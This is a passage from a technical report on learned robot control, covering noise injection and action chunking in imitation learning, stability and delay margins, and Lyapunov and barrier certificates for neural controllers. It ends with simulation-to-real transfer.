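Keeping noise-free runs matters because noisy runs alone can miss the states where an undisturbed robot spends its time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ and an expert that applies $u=-x$. Without noise, the robot reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, each new state equals the latest noise vector, and in many dimensions a random vector is rarely close to zero. For a robot with 12 actions, noise drawn uniformly from a 12-dimensional ball lands in the inner half of the radius once in 4,096 draws on average. The recordings would then contain almost no examples near zero. A policy could fit all of them perfectly and still act wrongly near zero, by an amount that grows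 with $\sigma^2$, whereas a single noise-free run would reveal the error.

Without clean runs, the developer would have to keep the noise tiny to limit this hidden error, but tiny noise gives little information about recovery. The combination allows noise as large as the smoothness of the dynamics and the policy permits. If the expert stabilizes the robot, the total squared deviation is then at most a constant times

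$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times \text{expected squared error on new demonstrations from the same mix}$$

For a given error, this bound grows linearly with the horizon, even on a machine that is unstable without control. Fitting the recorded demonstrations closely is not enough, because the network may still be wrong on new ones. The developer collects all the data before training, whereas DAgger needs the expert again in every round.

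### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that can fall over. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Demonstrations lasted up to 300 steps, and half of them were noise-free. For each setting, the researchers trained five policies and tested each one in 100 runs.

On HalfCheetah, the researchers tried noise levels from 0 to 1.0. The highest level changes each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Large enough noise raised the reward substantially, to about the level of DAgger and DART, an older method that shapes the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors. Both methods collected the same total number of demonstrations in five rounds. Clean labels improved performance, but it collapsed when the researchers recorded the noisy actions as labels. At a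 noise level of 0.5, they also varied the share of noise-free runs from 0 to 100%, which made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

Humanoid tolerates less disturbance because an episode ends when the body falls. The researchers tried noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, and set the largest so that the recordings still contained about 80% of the possible steps. Simple noise reliably improved the policies, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. The researchers attribute DAgger's problem to poor runs by the learned policy. DAgger labels whatever states the current policy reaches, and if the body falls early, many of those states are not very useful.

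These experiments support using noise instead of repeated corrections when the expert is a network that responds immediately. A person steering a robot hand may find the noise distracting, and in delicate work it could ruin the demonstration. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Their proof also assumes smooth dynamics, which excludes the jumps that occur when contact begins or ends.

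### When the demonstrator has a memory

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that long execution horizons mainly compensate for policies' limited memory. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Those frames aren't enough to determine when a pause should end, as in the drawer example from the last section. If the policy executes the whole pause as one chunk, it doesn't have to determine the end point from the frames.

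If a policy learned to start moving with a probability of one in ten at each step of a pause, about 4% of its pauses would last more than 30 steps. Real diffusion policies get stuck more often than that. Zeng and colleagues saw robots hover over a part and repeat the same alignment movement without ever grasping it. They note that a policy that had repeated such a cycle once was likely to repeat it many times. An action chunk longer than the cycle carries the robot past the point where it would start the cycle again.

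They tested the idea on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, inserting a gear, and completing four chores in a kitchen. The policies saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. For each task, the researchers compared human demonstrations with those of an artificial expert that acted only on information the policy could also observe. For each number of executed actions, they ran 500 test episodes with each of five saved versions of a policy.

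With human demonstrations, success first rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew. With the memoryless experts, the best horizon was 1 in all four tasks, and success declined almost steadily at longer horizons. The cleanest comparison is in the table-leg task, where the researchers gave the same scripted expert a memory by adding hidden plans, waits of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements. The best horizon was then longer than 1, as with human demonstrations.

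The exception was training on only 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task, where Zeng and colleagues found that a horizon of 4 worked best even with the memoryless expert. They attribute this to compounding errors. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data shifted the preference towards shorter horizons only slightly.

They also tried to remove compounding errors directly with three rounds of human-gated corrections. They started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations and added 40 corrections per round, separately for each of five execution horizons. The preference shifted slightly towards short horizons with the memoryless expert, but not noticeably with the expert that had a memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless hovering, because the expert who supplied them also acted from memory. This fits DAgger's guarantee, since $\varepsilon_N$ stays large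 however many corrections the expert provides if no policy with two frames of input can predict the expert's actions.

### Giving the policy a longer history

If missing history is the problem, longer input should make frequent feedback useful again. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of past frames the policy sees (the context length) from 2 to 20 on the table-leg task. With 200 human demonstrations, the best execution horizon fell from 6 actions at 2 frames to 1 or 2 actions at 16 and 20 frames. The other three simulated tasks showed the same trend.

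With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, the best policies saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time. They succeeded in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six actions at a time. Chance could explain this 2.6-point difference, since its standard error is about 1.7 points with 500 episodes per result. Both figures are also the best of many settings. The evidence that longer context makes short horizons work is stronger than the evidence that it raises the highest achievable success rate.

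The results on two real-world tasks with a two-armed robot follow the same pattern. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other it had to slide a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. The training sets contained 516 and 540 demonstrations, and each percentage comes from 20 trials.

| Frames of context | Pill: 2, 4 or 8 actions executed | Slip: 2, 4 or 8 actions executed |
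|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 60%, 75% | 60%, 40%, 80% |
| 8 | 90%, 80%, 60% | 85%, 70%, 55% |
| 12 | 75%, 70%, 60% | 75%, 65%, 65% |

With two actions per look, increasing the history from 2 frames to 8 raised the combined result from 22 successes in 40 trials to 35 in 40, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The best two-frame setting, with eight actions per look, succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, which is too close to 35 to tell which setting is better. Success fell when the history was extended to 12 frames. A longer history gives the network more ways to encounter unfamiliar input, so it needs more data.

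### What the two papers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues' tool-hang expert had no memory, but action chunks still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training set had only 50 or 100 demonstrations. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and they argue that keeping only its successful runs could make the data look as if the expert had a memory.

The second explanation is weak. That expert was deterministic and saw the full state, so discarding failed runs changes which states appear in the data but not which action belongs to each state. The first explanation is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped with a memoryless expert at 100 demonstrations. However, they varied the amount of data on only one task, and nobody has shown that the advantage on tool hang disappears with more demonstrations.

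Zeng and colleagues also added a little noise to the scripted expert's actions in their memoryless demonstrations of the gear task, because perfect insertions would have covered such a narrow range of situations that the policy could easily stray outside it. Such variety reduces compounding errors, so their result for this task doesn't show that the errors would be harmless without it.

They also tested Zhang and colleagues' noise procedure, using the expert with memory. Moderate noise raised success at several execution horizons but didn't clearly favour short ones. They don't regard this as a clean test, because noise can make the expert's intentions harder to infer. It also spoils the later actions in a recorded chunk, which respond to disturbances the policy could not have foreseen at the start.

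Lazzati and colleagues give a third account, in which memory explains only part of the benefit. Across the Libero-90 tasks, the gain from chunking was hardly related to how much better an older observation predicted the demonstrator's action. They also built delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier, when fewer errors had accumulated. On Libero-90, these policies succeeded in 94.0% of trials, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for policies that used the current observation.

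On tool hang, the delayed policy succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunks. A network trained on chunks learns to predict each action from observations of many ages, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that it therefore acts like an ensemble. When they picked the delay at random at each step, success rose to 71.8%. Combining several separately trained networks raised the chunked policy's success rate to 87.6%. In three tasks on a real Franka arm, random delays matched or exceeded chunking.

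Libero and the three real tasks had 50 demonstrations each, which is within the range of data where Zeng and colleagues also expect compounding errors to matter. The difference in data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues found that policies with a long history usually perform badly. Their results hold at control rates of 15 to 20 Hz, but at 50 to 60 Hz delayed policies could no longer match chunks.

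These accounts are compatible. Chunks can limit compounding errors on a stable robot when data are scarce, which Zeng and colleagues accept at 100 demonstrations. Chunks can also help a policy with little history handle pauses and hidden plans, which Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow for. A developer of a position-controlled arm who has several hundred varied demonstrations should therefore test a context of perhaps 8 frames with short execution horizons before settling on long chunks.

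### Robots that are not open-loop stable

None of this supports using long action chunks on a robot that is unstable without feedback. Zeng and colleagues' policies commanded gripper movements or joint velocities, not torques, and their results favour shorter execution horizons. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee excludes unstable robots, and HalfCheetah is an example of what can happen when a developer ignores that condition.

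The earlier example, $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$ with a motor that can't deliver more than 0.05, shows roughly how long a robot can safely act without a new observation. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. If the robot starts at zero and makes no corrections, the deviation passes 0.4 after 17 steps, or about a third of a second at 50 Hz. Beyond 0.4, even full force can't overcome both the growth and the continuing error. The execution horizon has to be well below 17 steps so that the next chunk can still correct the deviation.

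An engineer should first try to add a fast low-level controller so that the system the policy controls is stable, then check that it stays stable during contact. If that isn't possible, the policy should act on fresh observations at every step, and the training data must show recoveries. If the expert can stabilize the robot, adding noise during demonstrations while keeping the labels clean is a sensible start, because the expert remains in control during collection. The noise should begin small and increase only while the expert still recovers reliably. Once the policy can keep the robot upright long enough to reach useful states, the engineer can collect corrections, preferably in a simulator or with a harness. A longer history can help the policy infer what the demonstrator intended, but it can't make up for recoveries missing from the demonstrations.

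## How much mismatch a feedback loop tolerates

A feedback loop's stability margin is the mismatch it can tolerate before errors start to grow. Engineers usually measure it for one kind of change at a time. The gain margin is the factor by which the robot's response to an action can change before the loop becomes unstable. Real motors that are stronger than the simulated ones, for example, would change this response. The delay margin is the extra time that can pass between a measurement and the action that responds to it before the loop becomes unstable.

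The phase margin expresses a lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full period of an oscillation. Engineers read it at the crossover frequency, where a signal comes back from one trip around the loop with its size unchanged. If the phase margin is $\varphi$ degrees and the crossover frequency is $f_c$ hertz, the delay margin in seconds is

$$\tau = \frac{\varphi}{360\,f_c}$$

For a given phase margin, a faster controller tolerates less extra delay. A phase margin of 60 degrees allows 167 milliseconds at a crossover frequency of 1 Hz, but only 33 milliseconds at 5 Hz.

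### What one step of delay can do

Suppose a robot's deviation from its path follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$, and the controller applies $u=-1.5x$. Each step multiplies the deviation by $-0.5$, so the robot overshoots the path but ends up half as far from it.

Now suppose the action arrives one step late. The deviation then follows $x(t+1) = x(t) - 1.5\,x(t-1)$. Substituting $x(t)=z^t$ gives

$$z^2 - z + 1.5 = 0$$

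The two solutions are complex numbers whose product is 1.5, so each has a magnitude of $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$, and the error grows by about 22% per step. The deviation runs 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6. After 50 steps, or one second at 50 Hz, the oscillation is about 25,000 times as large.

The gentler rule $u=-0.5x$ also halves the error at every step when there is no delay. The table shows the factor by which each rule eventually multiplies the error per step.

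| Delay | $u=-0.5x$ | $u=-1.5x$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 step | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 2 steps | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 3 steps | 1.02 | 1.29 |

Delays can also include fractions of a step. If the robot holds each action until the next one arrives, the rule with gain 1.5 becomes unstable at a delay of two thirds of a step, which is 13 milliseconds at 50 Hz. The rule with gain 0.5 becomes unstable at about 2.7 steps, or 54 milliseconds. Both rules would remain stable with the 5-millisecond delay that Miller and colleagues modelled for Spot, but neither would with the 76-millisecond delay that Weddington and colleagues measured on the Mini Pupper 2.

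The gain margins also differ. Without delay, this system is stable for any gain between 0 and 2, so under the gentle rule it stays stable until the robot responds 4 times as strongly as the model predicts. Under the other rule, the limit is 1.33 times.

### Small model errors are cheap until they are not

A controller can also fail because its model has the wrong dynamics. Suppose the deviation follows $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$ and an engineer estimates $a$ as $\hat a$. The rule $u=-\hat a x$ cancels the modelled factor, so in the model the deviation disappears after one step. On the robot, the model error $\delta = a-\hat a$ is left over and becomes the closed-loop factor:

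$$x(t+1) = \delta\,x(t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} x(t)^2 = \frac{x(0)^2}{1-\delta^2}$$

The smallest possible sum is $x(0)^2$, since no action can undo the initial deviation. The sum is about 1% above that minimum when $\delta=0.1$ and 33% above it when $\delta=0.5$. It reaches 5.3 times the minimum at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99, and at 1 the sum grows without limit. Over a run of 50 steps, raising $\delta$ from 0.95 to 1.05 raises the sum from 10 times the minimum to about 1,270 times.

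An engineer who tests this controller on slightly wrong models would see almost no loss of performance and might conclude that it tolerates model error well. The test would not show how much larger the error can get before performance collapses.

The general version of this result concerns the linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linear system with random disturbances. It minimizes the average of the squared deviations and squared actions. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study what happens when an engineer fits a model to data and then designs the controller as if the model were exact, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. If every matrix in the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then

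$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $C$ depends on the system. Halving the model error cuts this bound to a quarter. Model error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times as much data reduces the bound tenfold.

An earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which plans for the worst model within $\varepsilon$, has a bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, but its bound holds for larger model errors. Ignoring the model error is therefore better when the model is very accurate but riskier otherwise. This conclusion comes from comparing upper bounds, though Mania and colleagues note that Dean's experiments showed both effects.

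The constant $C$ also contains a factor $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ describes how slowly errors fade under the best possible controller. This factor is 5.3 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a machine that recovers slowly from disturbances needs a much more accurate model.

Training a policy in a single fixed simulator is a kind of certainty equivalence, because the policy is optimized as if the simulator were exact. The theorem doesn't cover neural policies or contact, but it explains why such a policy may transfer almost perfectly to one robot and fail on another that differs only slightly more from the simulator.

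### Optimal controllers can have almost no margin

Control engineers knew in the 1970s that a continuous-time linear quadratic regulator always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and a gain margin of at least a factor of two, provided it measures the full state. Most robots measure only some variables, with noise, and use a filter to estimate the rest. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that a regulator relying on such a filter has no guaranteed margins, even when both are optimal.

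Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables, of which the controller measures one. The designer chooses a weight $q$ on deviations and assumes a disturbance level $\sigma$. Let $m$ be the real response to an action divided by the modelled response, so that a perfect model has $m=1$. With $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, the loop can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}$$

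With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and the range is 0.92 to 1.01. A motor 1% stronger than modeled would make the robot unstable, although the controller is optimal for the model. Larger weights shrink the range further, and no choice of these weights keeps the robot stable if motor strength increases by more than 6.25%.

The example is unstable without control, but Doyle adds that stable systems with equally small margins are easy to construct. His result is consistent with the quadratic bound that Mania and colleagues prove, which also covers controllers with noisy measurements. Their bound holds only when the model error is below a threshold, and in Doyle's example that threshold can be made arbitrarily small.

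Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. One remedy he proposed was to add fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes the estimate somewhat less accurate but increases the margin. Neural policies that take noisy or partial observations have no general guarantee of a margin either, so designers have to test them too.

### Which models are close enough

To predict whether a controller will transfer, an engineer needs a measure that counts two systems as close when feedback makes them behave alike. George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary proposed such a measure around 1980, the gap metric, which compares the pairs of input and output signals that each system can produce. Glenn Vinnicombe later developed a version that is easier to compute. For systems with one input and one output, it takes the largest value over all frequencies of

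$$\frac{|P_1-P_2|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1|^2}\;\sqrt{1+|P_2|^2}}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two systems' responses at a given frequency. A further condition on their unstable parts must also hold, and otherwise the distance is 1, the maximum. The denominator discounts differences at frequencies where both systems respond strongly, because feedback suppresses them there.

For the three textbook systems from the start of the report, this gives a distance of only 0.02 between $P_1=100/(s+1)$ and the unstable $P_3=100/(s-1)$. The distance between $P_1$ and $P_2$, which differ by two short lags, is 0.89. A loop's stability margin is defined on the same scale, and a controller that stabilizes one system also stabilizes every system closer to it than that margin. With the simple feedback in the example, the margin around $P_1$ is 0.71. The theorem therefore guarantees that the controller stabilizes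 $P_3$ but not $P_2$, and the loop does become unstable on $P_2$.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe their argument about imitation as related to the gap metric but different in important ways. The gap metric compares two known systems, while their learner has recordings that fit both systems.

Computing the distance requires linear models of the simulator and the robot. Engineers can linearize a drone near hover or an arm near a fixed pose, but a walking robot with a neural policy has no single linear model, so the practical way to find its margin is to experiment.

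### Measuring the margin of a learned policy

A policy's score in the simulator is weak evidence of its margin. In a simulator without delay, the rules $u=-0.5x$ and $u=-1.5x$ get the same score for any reward that depends only on the size of the deviation, because both halve it at every step. Training on such a reward would therefore not favour $u=-0.5x$, although its delay margin is four times as large. If the reward also favoured faster motion, training could select for a smaller margin.

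To measure the margin, a developer freezes the policy and gradually makes the simulator worse. Delaying each action by a few more milliseconds at a time until the robot falls gives the delay margin. Scaling the motor torques up and down until the robot fails gives the gain margin in both directions. Pushing the robot with increasing force shows the largest disturbance it can recover from. This test matters because small disturbances never reach the motors' limits.

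Testing one change at a time overstates the tolerance, because the real robot differs from the simulator in several ways at once. Under the rule $u=-0.5x$, the response can be up to 4 times as strong as the model predicts when there is no delay. With two steps of delay, the limit falls to 1.24 times. A developer should therefore repeat the gain test at the largest plausible delay, and the push test with the largest plausible gain and delay together.

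As delay grows, recovery slows before the robot starts to fall, which gives a developer early warning. In the table above, the gentle rule's factor rises from 0.50 to 0.71 to 0.94 with increasing delay, so the robot still recovers from a push but oscillates for longer. On hardware, where a fall is expensive, a developer can put the robot in a harness, increase the delay in small steps while pushing the robot lightly, and stop adding delay when the oscillations take clearly longer to fade.

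A policy may have much less margin on the robot than in simulation. If it tolerates 20 milliseconds more delay than the simulator includes, and the real robot has 15 milliseconds more, only 5 milliseconds are left for everything the developer hasn't measured. The margin measured in simulation also applies only to the speeds, surfaces and tasks tested.

### Choosing the gains of a position controller

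The feedback loop around a learned manipulation policy includes the position controller beneath it, so the controller's stiffness and damping affect how much mismatch the loop tolerates. In their study of controller gains, Bronars and colleagues found that stiff, heavily damped controllers oscillate on a real Franka arm. They also directly tested whether a well-fitted simulator predicts transfer.

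For each combination of stiffness and damping, the researchers moved the real arm along sine waves and adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the motion. They then trained a policy to reach targets in that simulator, ran it on the arm 30 times, and measured how far each real motion diverged from a simulated motion with the same starting position.

Stiff, heavily damped controllers had a fitting error more than ten times smaller than other settings, but they had the largest divergence once a policy chose the targets. Varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10% during training did not remove the oscillation.

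The researchers' explanation fits the textbook example of $P_1$ and $P_2$. Strong damping hides joint flexing and high stiffness hides friction, so leaving these effects out of the simulator makes little difference when the arm follows a smooth command. But a stiff controller also turns small deviations into large torques. When the policy reacts to a flaw in the simulator, the arm moves into states it rarely reached in training, and the policy reacts to those as well.

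Lowering the controller's stiffness doesn't necessarily make the whole loop less stiff, because the policy's reactions also affect how the robot responds. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy to hold a pose stiffly with a soft controller, and another to yield to pushes with a stiff controller. A developer therefore has to measure how much mismatch the loop tolerates with the policy running.

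Jitter dropped at lower control rates, most sharply between 50 and 20 Hz. This is unusual, because holding each command for longer adds delay, which normally reduces how much mismatch the loop tolerates. A robot that doesn't settle by itself between commands would probably do worse at these rates.

Soft, heavily damped controllers also kept their advantage for behaviour cloning in a test on the real arm, with 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings. People steering the arm did not find these controllers noticeably harder to use. In 1,297 trials with 12 people, the soft, heavily damped settings were about as good as the others once each person had adjusted how strongly the arm responded to the hand controller. The tracking data in several large robot datasets nevertheless suggest that their creators mostly used stiff controllers.

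Reinforcement learning in simulation found successful policies at all four extremes of stiffness and damping after the researchers retuned the training, so success in simulation is not a basis for choosing between these settings. A soft, heavily damped controller is a sensible starting point, although the transfer tests covered only reaching with one type of arm. Different settings might work better for tasks with hard contact.

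### Lyapunov functions, barriers and safety filters

Experiments test only the runs someone tries, whereas a certificate is a function used with a model of the robot to prove a property of every state in a region.

A Lyapunov function $V$ certifies stability around a single target state, rather than between a pair of runs. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every control step. If this holds wherever $V\le c$, the robot can't leave that region, because leaving would require $V\$ to rise. For the earlier system $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$ with the rule $u=-0.3x$, the distance $V=|x|$ is a Lyapunov function. With the motor limited to 0.05, the certified region ends at $|x|=0.5$.

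A control barrier function certifies safety, which means staying out of certain states whether or not the robot reaches its goal. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it as a function $B$ that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $B\ge 0$, some action $u$ within the motors' limits must satisfy

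$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha\,B(x) \;\ge\; 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value of $B$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts with $B\ge 0$ can stay there.

For a gripper moving towards a shelf, $B$ can be the distance to the shelf. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the gripper may approach at up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, and at up to 1 centimetre per second when it is 1 centimetre away. This assumes the gripper can change speed instantly. If it is moving at 50 centimetres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 centimetres to stop, so at a distance of 5 centimetres it cannot avoid a collision. A valid barrier must subtract the braking distance from the distance to the shelf, and the equivalent correction for a robot with many joints is hard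 to find.

A safety filter uses the barrier while the robot runs. The policy proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. If the policy commands the gripper to approach at 8 centimetres per second from 5 centimetres away, the filter reduces the speed to 5 centimetres per second. For many robots, $\dot B$ depends linearly on the action, so finding that action is a small optimization problem, solvable at every control step. The policy can be any neural network, because the proof concerns only the filter. But the filter doesn't make the policy better at its task, and the robot may stop safely in front of the shelf and never finish.

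### Training a certificate and proving it

Engineers can rarely write down such functions for a nonlinear robot, so researchers train neural networks to serve as $V$ or $B$. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train one network as the Lyapunov function and another as the controller. They start both from the solution for a linearized robot, then sample states and penalize every state where $V$ isn't positive or doesn't decrease. Another penalty keeps $V$ high at the edge of the state space, which enlarges the certified region.

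Low penalties on the sampled states do not guarantee that the conditions hold between them. Many methods therefore search for states that violate a condition, called counterexamples, add them to the training data and train again. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to check. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) trains the network directly on the bounds that the verifier will later compute. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this made verification more than 11 times faster and the certified region 164 times larger than with an earlier method that trained on counterexamples.

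The proof usually works by dividing the state space into boxes. For each box, the verifier calculates a lower limit on the margin by which the condition holds anywhere inside. If the limit is positive, the condition is proven for that box. If not, the verifier splits the box in two and checks each half. Vertovec and colleagues use simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) instead of boxes. On the largest problem they solved, their method examined about three million regions in 36 minutes. On a smaller problem it took 1.7 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for dReal, an older general-purpose solver.

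The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If a verifier had to cut every axis into ten parts, a system with two variables would need 100 boxes, one with eight would need 100 million, and one with twelve would need a trillion. A quadruped with 12 joints has 36 variables: an angle and a speed for each joint, and 12 more for the position, orientation and motion of the body. Better bounds greatly slow the growth. For eight variables, Wei and colleagues prove that making the precision ten times finer multiplies their worst-case number of boxes by 100 million if the verifier uses only the network's Lipschitz constant, and by 10,000 if it also uses the slope at the centre of each box.

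### How large a system can be in 2026

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain* (2025) shows how the evidence for stability weakens as systems grow. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the researchers proved in about 21 hours that the controller brings the system close to its target from anywhere in the certified region. For a quadrotor in a vertical plane, which has six, they took 58 hours to prove a weaker result, that it never leaves a certain region. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has twelve, they proved nothing. More than a million sampled flights all reached the target, but a longer search often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. Such states mean the function isn't a valid certificate, but the controller could still be stable, since a different function might certify it.

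A year later, Wei and colleagues verified a six-variable quadrotor in about eight minutes and an eight-variable robot arm in 9.5 hours, both on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Their proofs are stronger in that they allow for disturbances. The times aren't directly comparable, since the networks and conditions differ.

Language models offer a way to avoid the boxes. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate as a formula, along with a controller where the task needs one. Automatic solvers check the conditions, and where they fail, the language model writes a proof for the proof checker Lean. The method verified 81 of 105 test systems, and for 22 of those 81 the solvers alone could not prove every condition. The Lean proofs do not need to exclude a small region around the target or approximate functions such as the cosine, as earlier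 verifiers often did. However, the test systems are short equations, and only 25 of them have five or more state variables. A formula that a language model can reason about is also very different from a neural policy with thousands of weights.

Some certificates cover a controller with limited sensors, the case in which Doyle found no guaranteed margin. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that estimates its state from sensor readings, here six lidar distances. The proof covers the controller and the estimator together. None of these works includes a comparable certificate for a policy that acts on camera images or for a walking robot.

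### When the model in the proof is wrong

The usual objection to certificates is that they apply to a model of the robot rather than the robot itself. For example, a Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, to make the problem easier for the verifiers. A successful proof therefore applies to an approximation of an idealized quadrotor.

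Robust control answers the objection by building room for error into the certificate. Suppose that in the model, each step reduces $V$ to at most 0.95 times its previous value. The real robot's next state differs from the model's by at most $w$, and $V$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L_V$, so the difference can raise $V$ by at most $L_V w$. If $L_V=2$ and $w=0.01$, then

$$V(t+1) \;\le\; 0.95\,V(t) + 0.02$$

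This is the error recursion from earlier in the report, so $V$ settles at or below $0.02/(1-0.95)=0.4$. The robot may never reach its target, but it gets close to it and stays close.

The region $V\le 0.4$ must lie inside the certified region, because the factor of 0.95 holds only there. If the certified region is $V\le 1$, a robot at its edge moves to at most 0.97 and stays inside. If the region is only $V\le 0.3$, a robot at its edge could move to 0.305, where nothing is guaranteed. In general, the certificate tolerates any error up to

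$$w \;=\; \frac{(1-0.95)\,c}{L_V}$$

where $V\le c$ is the certified region. With $c=1$ and $L_V=2$, the tolerance is 0.025. If the error is instead proportional to the deviation, as with a motor that is too strong, it changes the factor itself. An error that adds up to $0.03V$ leaves a factor of 0.98, and one that adds $0.06V$ could make the robot unstable.

Wei and colleagues include this allowance in both the training and the proof. Their networks must make $V$ decrease everywhere outside a small region around the target, for every disturbance up to a stated size, which can vary with the state. In one simulated test, on an inverted pendulum with friction and an oscillating torque, they certified 72 to 75% of the state space, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method and 23% for a linear quadratic regulator. If the uncertainty is in a parameter such as a mass, and the equations depend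 on it linearly, only its smallest and largest values need to be checked.

This reply is mathematically sound, but justifying the value of $w$ is difficult. It requires showing that the real robot stays within $w$ of the model at every state in the region, including states no one has recorded. Recordings can't prove this, though they can show that $w$ is too small.

Some mismatches don't fit the form. When a foot lands slightly earlier than the model predicts, its velocity jumps, and a $w$ large enough to cover the jump would leave no certified region. With a delay, the next state depends on earlier actions that aren't part of the state. An engineer can add those actions to the state, but each added variable makes verification harder.

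The simulations in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) suggest how much a robot's safety can depend on components without a safety proof. A quadrotor flew among obstacles with a neural barrier and a safety filter. An additional check examined each filtered action and could trigger a brake, a simple fallback controller. None of 576 flights hit an obstacle with the check, while 5 did without it, by at most 6.6 centimetres. The check or the brake intervened in 2 to 13% of steps, and the researchers say their results depend on these uncertified components as well as on the barrier.

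A certificate is most useful for a low-dimensional part of the robot with well-understood physics, such as an arm moving freely or a drone in open air. It lets engineers check whether the robot's next state lies within $w$ of the prediction, instead of having to check thousands of future steps. Ordinary measurements can test this without risking a crash, as long as they cover the states the policy will visit.

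## Training in simulation for transfer to a real robot

A developer can make the simulator more like the robot or train the policy to tolerate the differences between them. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both in a loop. The developer makes the simulator as accurate as is practical, trains the policy to cope with the remaining gap, tests it on the robot, then corrects the simulator and trains again. A more accurate simulator reduces the model error that uses up the stability margin, while a more tolerant policy has a larger margin.

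### Noise in early simulations

Training for tolerance is older than deep learning. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace it to Nick Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. This was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. Two years later, Jakobi argued that a controller that works reliably in a suitably noisy simulation will transfer, however inaccurate the simulation is.

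Most early experiments used small wheeled robots, which stay put or settle quickly when no command arrives. In *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains* (2004), Gomez and Miikkulainen tested an unstable system, a cart that must balance two poles of different lengths. They trained a neural network on 500 recorded steps to predict the cart's next state, then evolved controllers in this learned simulator. They tested each controller in a second simulation, which used the exact equations of motion and stood in for a real cart. A controller succeeded if it balanced both poles for 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes.

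Without noise, every controller failed within 50 steps (one second). With noise added to the sensor readings, only two of 300 controllers succeeded. Adding noise to the state itself after each predicted step worked far better. With the most accurate model and the strongest noise, 91% of controllers transferred.

Gomez and Miikkulainen attribute the difference to the kind of controller that each type of noise favoured. Sensor noise favoured controllers that quickly steadied the poles in the learned model, but the same actions made the exact system diverge. Controllers trained with noise in the state had to recover from states the model had not predicted, and the cart also ends up in such states when the model is wrong. Reliable transfer still required an accurate model, so Jakobi's claim doesn't seem to hold for unstable machines.

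### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification is the standard way to shrink the gap between the simulator and the robot. The developer sends known commands to the robot, records its motion, runs the same commands in the simulator, and adjusts masses, friction and delays until the two motions match. This assumes that some setting of these parameters makes the simulator accurate, and that the recorded motion is varied enough to find it.

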